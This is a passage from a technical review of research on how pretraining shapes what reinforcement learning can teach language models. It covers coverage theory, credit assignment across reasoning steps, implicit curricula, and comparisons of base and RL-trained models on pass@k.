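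The result also depended on model size. The one-billion-parameter model moved to English solutions, although these were its rarest type of output at the start and TinyGSM code was more accurate. It ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same data. Perhaps English allows more improvement once a model is large enough to do the arithmetic without running code.

These results are a reason to be cautious about studies of released models, because nobody knows which formats their pretraining data contained. The results do not show that RL only selects among formats learned in pretraining. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had seen only one format and still improved, partly by following that format's conventions more consistently. RL on GSM8K also improved the larger models' scores on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems.

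| Worked problems in pretraining | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| TinyGSM and both OpenMathInstruct sets | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the OpenMathInstruct data, which contains problems resembling those in MATH, but this holds only for OpenMathInstruct2. OpenMathInstruct1 also draws on MATH problems, yet the model whose pretraining included it gained four points, slightly fewer than the model with TinyGSM alone. Pretraining on similar problems was evidently not enough, and the form or quality of the solutions may matter as much. On the much harder AIME competition problems, RL improved single-attempt accuracy little or not at all.

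### Starting RL after 4 billion tokens

All these researchers finished pretraining before they began RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and ran RL on each one. They trained other copies with SFT, or with SFT followed by RL, on the same problems.

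After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. By the usual rule of thumb for dividing computation between model size and data, a model of this size should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, so RL began to work at a fifth of that amount. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did as well as SFT on worked solutions followed by RL.

This is the strongest challenge to the usual order of training, but it challenges the two-stage recipe less. The recipe requires basic skills before RL, however many tokens they take to learn, and an accuracy of 2% means that the model already had some of the necessary skills. If it had solved every problem 2% of the time, 48% of its groups of 32 answers would have contained at least one correct answer.

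The corpus also made it easier to start RL early. About 20% of it was high-quality mathematics, and it included scientific papers, question-and-answer sites and a collection of instruction-following tasks. If the proportions stayed constant, the model had trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics before the first successful RL run. This mixture is closer to the mid-training data of a model like Olmo 3 than to ordinary web text, and Bansal and colleagues list the emphasis on mathematics as a limitation. A model trained on a typical web corpus would probably need many more tokens to learn the same skills.

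The 18% figure also comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, although they differed from the successful ones only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers left the failed runs out of their main results and show one in the appendix. In that run, reward on the training problems rose almost exactly as it did in the successful run, but reward on held-out problems never passed 10%, the reward for correct formatting alone. GSM8K accuracy barely rose, and pass@32 fell. RL's average effect at this stage can't be calculated without the share of runs that failed. The problem had disappeared by 10 billion tokens, so that is a safer estimate of when RL became reliable.

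The prompts also differed. The researchers showed the pretrained model eight worked examples before each question, because it couldn't follow the format without them, and showed the RL-trained model none. The pretrained model scored best with eight examples, so this didn't put it at a disadvantage. But the difference means that part of what RL taught was how to answer without examples.

### More mathematics or a larger model

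On the harder MATH problems, RL alone improved every copy of the model but never matched SFT followed by RL. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried pretraining a four-billion-parameter model on the same text. Separately, they tried keeping the original size and mixing in 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics.

The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller one did. With the extra mathematics, the gain from RL was much larger, and RL alone matched SFT and came closer to SFT followed by RL. The researchers conclude that pretraining data matters more than model size for how much a model can gain from RL.

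This is some of the best support for the recipe from ordinary mathematics, because the model learned the skills from text prediction and then improved more with RL. However, it read more text overall as well as more mathematics. Training another copy on 10 billion additional tokens of general text would have separated the two effects. Some of the added text also consisted of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model received an early form of the supervised training that RL alone was supposed to work without.

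The researchers also tested whether sampling more answers per problem would help a weak model, since a larger group is less likely to contain only failures. On a separate one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, they compared groups of five answers with groups of 64. Both reached about the same final accuracy, even on problems that the model solved at most 8 times in 64, and the smaller groups needed less computation. Larger groups may still help when successes are much rarer.

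### When does RL narrow the range of solutions?

Earlier studies, including Zhao and colleagues', found that RL improves accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the variety of a model's solutions. Bansal and colleagues saw this only when SFT came first. In the usual sequence, SFT greatly raised pass@32 on GSM8K and RL then lowered it slightly. When they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose substantially. They conclude that SFT causes the narrowing and that RL on its own expands what a model can do.

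SFT had already raised pass@32 before RL began, so RL had less room to raise it further. From 10 billion tokens, the model trained with RL alone started lower but reached about the same pass@32 as the models trained with SFT or with SFT followed by RL. Its larger rise is therefore weak evidence that RL explored more widely. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to tell a new ability from a rare one. Zhao and colleagues saw a slight narrowing even without a separate SFT stage, although their pretraining data was full of worked solutions, which may have had the same effect as SFT.

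Stronger evidence against SFT is that both forms of it lowered average scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by four to eight percentage points, while RL left them almost unchanged. But a version of SFT that used all of the roughly 23 available solutions to each problem gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL did. Few fields have so many solutions to each problem. Where they exist, training on them gives a model a variety of solutions that RL did not.

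Bansal and colleagues then tried both methods at once. At each step, one optimiser computes an update from an RL batch and another from an SFT batch, both starting from the same weights. The weights then change by the average of the two updates. Each optimiser keeps its own running statistics, so the two kinds of gradient do not distort each other's step sizes.

Of the methods that used one worked solution per problem, this parallel training had the best pass@32 at every stage of pretraining tested, and it kept the model's general abilities. Its accuracy on a single attempt was lower than that of either RL or SFT alone, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it beat the other methods "across metrics". Parallel training is more promising where a user can check many answers and keep the right one than where the first answer has to be correct.

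### Early and late starts compared

RL can start to work after a little pretraining and still work better after more. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran GRPO on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

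RL from weakly pretrained models gave limited gains. The lower a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the better it played after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. For a 20-million-parameter model with a small total budget, it was best to spend 95% on pretraining and only 5% on RL. The best share for RL rose to 32% at the largest budget tested.

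The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion mostly mathematical tokens. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that copies with a higher pass@k before RL also had a higher pass@k afterwards. Their experiment shows that RL can work after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, but it doesn't show that stopping pretraining there is a good choice.

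In chess, Shen and colleagues could also compute the probability a model gave to each legal move, which shows in more detail what RL changes. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred. The researchers describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but some were not that rare. A move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time.

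These opposite effects help explain why accuracy on one attempt rose steadily in the larger chess models while pass@16 stayed nearly flat. These models had all been through SFT before RL, so the result is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' account of narrowing but cannot test it.

### Rewards during pretraining

Some researchers want to use rewards in pretraining itself, rather than only afterwards. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting human text gives a model habits that later RL cannot undo. As a precedent, they cite Go, where DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had first imitated people.

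AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a 9×9 board. A program trained only with RL won 66% of its games against one that had imitated strong players before RL. The second program was penalized for drifting from what it had learned by imitation, and when the penalty was stricter, the RL-only program won 92%. The penalty clearly accounts for a good part of the difference. The researchers accept that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could reach the same standard.

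A Go program can win by chance when it plays random legal moves, but a language model choosing at random from about 40,000 tokens will almost never write a correct solution. Han and colleagues concede that this makes RL from scratch infeasible in language. They propose training first on invented tasks with a tiny vocabulary, then transferring the resulting habits of reasoning to language. They have not yet tried the transfer.

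Less radical methods keep ordinary text and change how the model learns from it. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes a short chain of reasoning before predicting the next token. The reward is the amount by which that reasoning raises the log-probability of the token that really follows:

reward = log p(token | text and reasoning) − log p(token | text)

If the reasoning raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Reasoning that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. The method needs no checker and can give a useful signal even when no answer is fully right, which would avoid the all-fail problem. Used in the last phase of pretraining, it raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%.

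Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, have the model predict a whole sentence, and a second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the original. The models had already finished pretraining and needed a round of SFT before the method would work, so this is closer to an additional stage than to a new form of pretraining. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 20.6% after SFT to 27.2%. Ordinary RL on problems with checkable answers reached 27.6% from the same SFT model, and using both methods in turn reached 29.9%. Ordinary RL could therefore also supply most of the gain, but the new method has a practical advantage because sentences are much more plentiful than problems with known answers.

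Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, used rewards from the start of pretraining with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. At each step, a stronger model rewrites the next 128 tokens of a document to make them safer, and a judge compares the rewrite with the small model's own continuation. The small model then trains on whichever the judge selects. This resembles rejection fine-tuning more than GRPO, because the model learns by predicting the chosen text's tokens.

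The judge preferred this model's writing to that of a standard Llama model of the same size in 32.4% of comparisons, against 1.3% for a model pretrained in the ordinary way on the same data. Its safety score was 97.5, compared with 85.2. A model that only predicted the rewrites, with no judge, scored 96.7, so almost all of the safety gain came from the rewritten text. The gain in quality came from the judge's choices. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the from-scratch model could combine skills.

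Early in training, the judge mostly chose the rewritten text because the small model's own continuations were poor. As the model improved, the judge chose its continuations more often. Although rewards were available from the first step, the model began by learning from text that another model had written.

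## What theory says about the starting model

An experiment can show that RL failed on a particular model, but seldom why. Theorists instead study systems simple enough to prove how training behaves, which requires strong assumptions. For the two-stage recipe, the most important assumption is what the model can do before RL begins. Some results concern only how often the model already produces good answers. Others assume that it has every atomic skill and address whether RL can teach it to combine them. These results can explain how composition arises, but they cannot show that the skills had to come first.

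### Coverage from next-token training

A model covers a good answer if it gives that answer enough probability for repeated sampling to find it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define this by comparing the model with the distribution that produced its training text. For a budget of N samples, their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ p_data(answer | prompt) / p_model(answer | prompt) ≥ N ]

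where the answer comes from the data distribution. It is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so despite the name, a lower value is better. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.1% in the model, the ratio is 100. The model then misses that answer at N = 64 but covers it at N = 128.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. In this method, the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best, so with right-or-wrong grading its success rate is pass@N. The proof doesn't extend to RL, although they suspect that methods like GRPO also need some form of coverage. Computing an ordinary model's coverage profile requires knowing the true distribution of its training text, so Qu's full-solution support is a practical counterpart.

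Training loss gives only a weak bound on coverage when answers are long. The loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p_data / p_model), and Cov_N is at most KL / (ln N − 1). KL adds up over tokens, so a model whose loss is 0.01 per token above the minimum has a KL of 10 on thousand-token answers. At N = 1,000 the bound is then 1.7, which is useless because Cov_N can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take about 7 × 10⁴³ samples.

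Chen and colleagues prove a better bound. For the model that best fits the training text, roughly,

Cov_N ≲ F / log N + G

F and G both shrink as the number of training examples grows, and neither depends explicitly on the length of the answers. The proof works because each training answer that the model makes N times too unlikely raises its total training loss by log N relative to the true distribution (6.9 when N is 1,000), so the best-fitting model cannot have many such answers.

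By contrast, a single answer can make the loss extremely large. Suppose the answer to some prompt is "yes" once in 1,000 times, and all 100 training examples happen to contain "no". The best fit to those examples gives "yes" zero probability, which makes KL infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of answers. In this sense, coverage improves faster than you would expect from the loss. When the researchers trained transformers on a graph problem, KL at the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage did not.

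However, the missing 0.1% could be the solutions that RL needs. The theorem concerns coverage of the data as a whole, and Chen and colleagues assume that the data contain correct answers with some minimum probability. If 10% of the answers in the data are correct, a model that misses a share ε of the data could miss up to 10ε of the correct answers. If only 0.1% are correct, it could miss up to 1,000ε. Worked solutions to hard combined problems are rare in ordinary text, so the guarantee is weakest for these problems, where the recipe most depends on it. The theorem also does not explain how training on single steps could give a model coverage of whole chains.

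The checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best place to start RL. On the graph problem, KL kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not always have the best pass@N. Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss played better chess after RL, but those models differed widely in size and training. Loss can track large differences like those and still be a poor guide for choosing between neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

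### What poor coverage costs RL

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study RL itself. They separate two costs that are easy to confuse: the number of answers the model has to sample, and the number that a checker has to grade. Their coverage coefficient compares the best achievable policy with the starting model:

C = max p_best(answer | prompt) / p_start(answer | prompt)

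The maximum is over all prompts and answers. If the best policy always gives a certain answer to a prompt and the starting model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, C is at least 10,000.

The researchers prove that any algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples of at least the order of

min{ C, exp(R / β) }

where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The second term appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000. With no penalty it disappears, and only C limits the cost.

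Poor coverage has to increase computation, but it need not increase the number of answers that must be graded. An earlier method called XPO seeks out informative answers, and the number it has to grade doesn't depend on coverage, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that also needs few graded answers and runs in time polynomial in C. Common RL methods, which rely on sampling a successful answer from the current model, need more computation and more graded answers when coverage is poor.

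This is the closest theory comes to proving that RL has a prerequisite. The starting model must already put enough probability on complete good answers, however it learned to do so. Competence at single steps does not guarantee this, since a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the chain about once in a million attempts. But Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a learner needs only coverage of each token if it can return to a partial answer and try other continuations instead of always starting again from the beginning. In this example, the relevant ratio falls from about a million to 2.

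The lower bound is a worst case, so some problems may have structure that makes them easier. The proofs also apply only when training reweights a fixed set of features, much as if RL changed only the last layer of a network.

### When the right step looks wrong

Coverage depends on whether good answers are within reach. RL also has to work out which steps made them good. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, treat a solution as a series of choices among operations the model already has, with a checker that inspects only the final result. Their task-advantage ratio for choosing an operation at a given step is

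ρ = P(pass | chosen) / P(pass | not chosen)

They prove that the expected change in the model's preference for that choice is proportional to

P(chosen | pass) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The first two factors affect only the size of the change, and the last determines its direction. RL therefore strengthens a choice when ρ is above 1 and weakens it when ρ is below 1, whether or not the choice belongs to the correct solution. Bayes' rule shows this more simply, since the odds of the choice among passing answers are ρ times its odds among all answers.

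In the researchers' smallest example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1. Writing 1 twice is therefore the only answer that passes for both prompts. Suppose the model writes 1 with the same probability at both steps.

| Chance of writing 1 | Pass rate if the first digit is 1 | Pass rate if the first digit is 2 | ρ for writing 1 first | Share of passing answers that begin with 1 |
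|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 | 67% |

In the first row, an answer with the correct first digit usually fails because the model gets the second digit wrong. Answers that start with 2 pass more often, so training on passing answers makes the correct first digit rarer. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model that starts below one third ends up always writing 2 and passing half the time, while one that starts above it reaches a perfect score.

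The weaker model passed 36% of the time and gave the fully correct answer 4% of the time, so it had ample support by any of the usual measures. This is a second way for a weak starting model to fail, separate from the all-fail group. It might explain some cases where RL achieved little despite having plenty of correct answers to reward, as in Ma and Anand's grid task.

The trap is fragile, though. It depends on a model that cannot adapt its choices to the prompt, because only the correct answer passes on prompt 2. It also depends on the algorithm. The paper describes sampling each prompt until an answer passes, but the proof pools passing answers from both prompts, and the easier prompt supplies 94% of them. If each prompt supplied half, the share of correct first digits would rise from 20% to 53%, and the trap would disappear. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. With very large groups,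 this would lower the threshold in this example from one third to one quarter.

Barzilai and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose that every correct choice multiplies the chance of passing by at least 1 + α, that every wrong choice lowers it, and that both remain true as the model improves. RL then finds the correct chain of S steps with high probability after a number of updates proportional to

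(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S / m) / m²

where m is the smaller of the target error rate and the model's lowest starting probability of a correct choice. Doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples the number of updates.

This counts updates, which the algorithm makes only on answers that pass, and leaves out the failed answers it samples along the way. If any mistake makes an answer fail, passing answers become exponentially rarer as chains grow, yet this is also the case in which α is largest and the theorem gives the fastest learning. So quadratic scaling is compatible with the large amount of sampling that Foster and colleagues measure.

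Whether α stays large depends on the problem. If a model recovers from each mistake with probability λ, then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ however long the chain is. With a 50% chance of recovery, for instance, each correct choice doubles the chance of passing. At the other extreme, any single mistake reduces the answer to a coin flip. In a version of this problem with 20 yes-or-no choices, a model that begins by choosing at random has an α of about one in 500,000. Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning resembles the first case, but they do not measure α in a real language model.

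### The horizon barrier

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a small transformer that performs single steps almost perfectly from the start. The prompt gives a starting state and L operations that each change it. At every step, the model must find the next operation in the prompt and apply it. The attention layer finds the operation, and another part of the network applies it. The researchers freeze this second part with weights that carry out any single operation, so RL only has to teach the attention layer to find the next one. At first, the attention layer attends equally to all L operations.

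They prove that RL learns chains up to a certain constant length. On chains more than twice that long, the untrained model does no better than guessing, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with length. The signal from chains of length L is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly how much more probable the correct next state is than an unrelated one. The table gives this signal for three values of Δ.

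| Length of chain | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.9 | Δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 0.000015 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 45 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.0009 | 0.006 |

At Δ = 0.5, the model can learn only from the shortest chains. Practice on those raises Δ, and by 0.9 the model can also learn from chains of 15 steps. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because training moves from easy problems to hard ones without anyone putting them in order. The table understates how hard long chains are at first, because spreading attention over more operations also lowers Δ.

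The spacing of the lengths determines how smoothly this works. If each length is a modest multiple of the one before, the short chains still provide a signal when the next length becomes learnable. If the gap is large, the model has almost finished learning the short chains by then, so 1 − Δ is tiny and progress stalls before jumping. Under the theorem, such stalls are much longer but not permanent. This gives a mechanism for Zhang and colleagues' edge of competence, which moves outward by itself if the training set always contains slightly harder problems.

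Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train two released models on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero throughout 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit numbers. When trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it progressed steadily from easy to hard problems and began to solve some nine-digit ones. When the mixture contained only three, six and nine digits, it never solved any nine-digit problems. For a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers compared a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits with one of 4, 10 and 18 digits. This is a weaker test of spacing because the second mixture also extends to much harder problems.

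SFT does not face the same barrier. The researchers prove that the same network learns to handle chains well beyond the critical length when trained on worked solutions, which provide a signal at every step. This fits Shin and colleagues' experiment, in which RL on five-function strings failed until a short round of SFT on composed solutions. The theory gives a reason to include some combined examples in the first stage, or to begin RL with very short combinations.

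The theory gives no evidence that the atomic skill had to come first, because every model in it has that skill. The quality of the frozen part matters by construction, since RL can't change it. Huang and colleagues vary only the length of problems, and they point out that hard problems in practice may require rarer skills as well as more steps.

### Rare complete solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) assumes more about the training data. In its main task, the model sees d numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. A small share p of the training answers are long and include the running product after each number. The rest give only the result. For the input −1, −1, +1, a long answer is −1, +1, +1 and a short one is +1.

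A neural network learns the long form easily, because each step involves only two numbers. Computing the parity of many numbers in one step is extremely hard to learn, so the model guesses when it gives a short answer. If a fraction p of the training answers are long, the pretrained model writes a long, correct answer with probability p and a short guess the rest of the time. Half of the guesses are right, so its accuracy when sampling is (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% when p is a quarter.

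With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the same model can do no better than chance. A long answer begins by copying the first number, and half of the short answers happen to begin with that number too. If p is 25%, then 62.5% of answers start this way: 25% are long answers and 37.5% are short answers that happen to match. After that first number, stopping is therefore more likely than continuing, so the model always stops. The researchers prove, for a simplified linear model, that greedy decoding produces the long answer only when p exceeds one third. Transformers had about the same threshold. With 50 numbers and a small enough share of long answers, their accuracy under greedy decoding was still no better than chance after nearly 13 million training sequences.

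RL then works quickly. Long answers always pass and short ones pass half the time, so each round of training on passing answers doubles the odds of a long answer. If long answers start at 1%, their share exceeds one third after six rounds, and greedy decoding is then always correct. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is efficient unless long solutions are exponentially rare. Their proof uses a reward that checks every step of a long answer, but in experiments, rewarding only the final number usually worked too.

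The result explains how RL can seem to create an ability from nothing. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on multiplying five-digit numbers, with working shown in a quarter of the examples, went from almost 0% accuracy under greedy decoding to 100% during RL. But the training data contained complete correct solutions, and the model was already producing them when sampled before RL. RL made them more common and did not have to assemble them from separate skills. If the data had contained no long solutions, there would have been no such solutions for RL to make more common. In the hardest case tested, with seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of examples, the model never learned to produce solutions with working during pretraining, and RL could not help.

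Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with working shown in 5% of the solutions. RL soon raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions. Its accuracy then rose further, and it produced solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers attribute this later gain to what Llama had learned in its original pretraining, which their theory does not cover.

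### Rewards without information

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, ask which problems the RL stage should include. Their prompt lists the links of two chains of n points in scrambled order and names a starting point. The model writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that is the end of the chain it started on. They assume that after pretraining the model is slightly more likely to move forwards than backwards and has some chance of jumping to the other chain.

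From a distant starting point, this model almost always makes a jump. If each move had a 10% chance of a jump, the model would complete three moves without jumping 73% of the time, but 50 moves only 0.5% of the time. After a jump, it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so from a distant start it gets a reward about half the time, whatever it did earlier. A GRPO group would contain a mix of passes and failures, and DAPO would keep the problem, but the rewards would carry almost no information about which moves were good.

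The researchers prove that if every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. If a share c of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the time needed is only of the order of

n² / (c × ε²)

After that, each move is forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even from starting points that weren't in training. Easy problems don't need to be common, since halving their share only doubles the bound. The proof also requires all the other problems to start far from the end, but experiments with intermediate problems also worked.

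Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations that require several dependent calculations. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at complexity 15 and, at complexity 20, a transformer they had pretrained on simpler versions of the task.

| Problems in RL | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Transformer pretrained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the complexity in the test | 52.9% | 43.2% |
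| Every complexity up to the test's | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier problems only, up to 10 or 17 | 91.6% | 78.7% |

The model trained on hard problems alone solves half the test, so the paper overstates the result by calling it a complete failure to generalise. Still, the mixtures have a large advantage. This advantage persisted with the number of difficulty levels and the share of hardest problems held fixed, so variety alone cannot account for it. RL on only the very easiest problems also failed.

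The theory covers a single-layer transformer without the usual nonlinearity, and it assumes the model starts with a weak version of the atomic skill, making a single move. RL then improves the single move and the chain of moves together. In experiments, the main results held when the researchers dropped the simplifying assumptions and began from small random weights. When the training set included problems one move from the end, RL apparently taught the atomic skill as well. The task is only a toy one, but the result counts against the idea that skills must always come from text prediction first.

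### Three stages in one model

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining, SFT and RL with one set of equations. In pretraining, the model learns which directions in random data carry useful information and compresses the data accordingly. A simple classifier then makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row from the compressed data. SFT corrects each decision using labels that are sometimes wrong. RL gives a reward only if all T decisions are right, which happens with probability P^T when each is right with probability P.

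RL from scratch therefore starts with a plateau, which SFT shortens by raising P first. In this model, longer SFT also improved the final accuracy after RL, though that result depends on the learning rate and the constraint on the weights. The researchers saw a similar plateau when they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K. With RL alone, the model scored near zero at first, while copies trained with SFT beforehand improved sooner.

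Partial credit can also get the model off the plateau. When a task takes ten decisions, rewarding the model for getting at least nine right makes accuracy rise nine times as fast at the start as requiring all ten. Later, partial credit slows learning because the model keeps earning rewards for answers that contain a mistake.

Patel and colleagues also calculate how to divide a budget among pretraining, SFT and RL. Using all three stages worked better than following pretraining with only SFT or only RL. Noisier labels shifted the best split toward RL, and RL's best share rose and then fell as the total budget grew. Pretraining received the largest share, but the calculations count 1,000 updates on the whole dataset as part of it, so the exact proportions are weak evidence about language models. The calculations also leave out the expense of obtaining labels.

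The equations are approximations that the researchers checked against simulations, so most of these findings are numerical results rather than theorems. Better pretraining raises the best accuracy that SFT and RL can reach, with the avoidable error roughly halving for every fourfold increase in data. This ceiling follows directly from the assumption that the compression is frozen after pretraining, so later training can't recover information the compression discarded. In a real language model, RL can change every layer.

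A separate version of the model comes closest to testing the recipe. It has several skills, each with its own small classifier, and a task that takes a weighted sum of some of their outputs. Patel and colleagues vary how good the skills are before RL, which then trains both the skills and the weights. The time needed to reach 99% of the best performance falls exponentially as the starting skills improve. RL strengthens the skills that the task uses, while the unused ones decline slightly at first but are not lost.

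In this theoretical model, prior skill makes RL faster, and weaker skills can still improve during RL. But the model may overstate how easily RL improves weak skills. Patel and colleagues used a setting with eight yes-or-no decisions, where even random guessing earns a reward once in 256 attempts on average. A language model that lacks a necessary skill may be much less likely to guess a correct solution. Adding up outputs is also a much simpler way to combine skills than using the result of one step in the next.

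## Released models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Developers of open models often publish versions from both before and after RL. Researchers can test both on the same mathematics, code or image problems to see how RL performs outside synthetic tasks. But outsiders rarely know what the pretraining data contained, so when only the later version solves a problem, RL may have just strengthened a skill that the model had already learned weakly in pretraining.

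### More attempts favour the base model

In the best-known comparison, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from models before and after RL.

| Task | Before RL | RL-trained versions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
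| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained by Yue and colleagues | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RL, while the code and image models had been through fine-tuning first. In all three groups, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the earlier versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model eventually overtook an RL-trained version that had led by nearly 30 points with one attempt.

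Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved one new problem after RL but failed four it had solved before. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the total number it can solve.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems.

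| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled and pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300, the model's accuracy rose 16 points on its training problems but only three on new ones, and its pass@256 fell by more than four points. At 128 problems per step, it had by then gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so much of the narrowing may come from training too long on too little data. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on the same problems, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on new problems, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH-500.

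Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did better than its base model whether they were allowed few or many attempts per problem. It was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This result is consistent with the two-stage recipe, in which models learn new skills from text.

Yue and colleagues go further and say that all the reasoning in the RL-trained models was already present in the base models. Their direct evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

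### Checking for lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right in under 5% of attempts. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, which left 18 problems. The table shows how many of the hardest solved problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

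| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Image problems | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Guessing is also unlikely to explain the code results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. So the base models really could solve most of these problems. The AIME numbers are too small to show which version could solve more.

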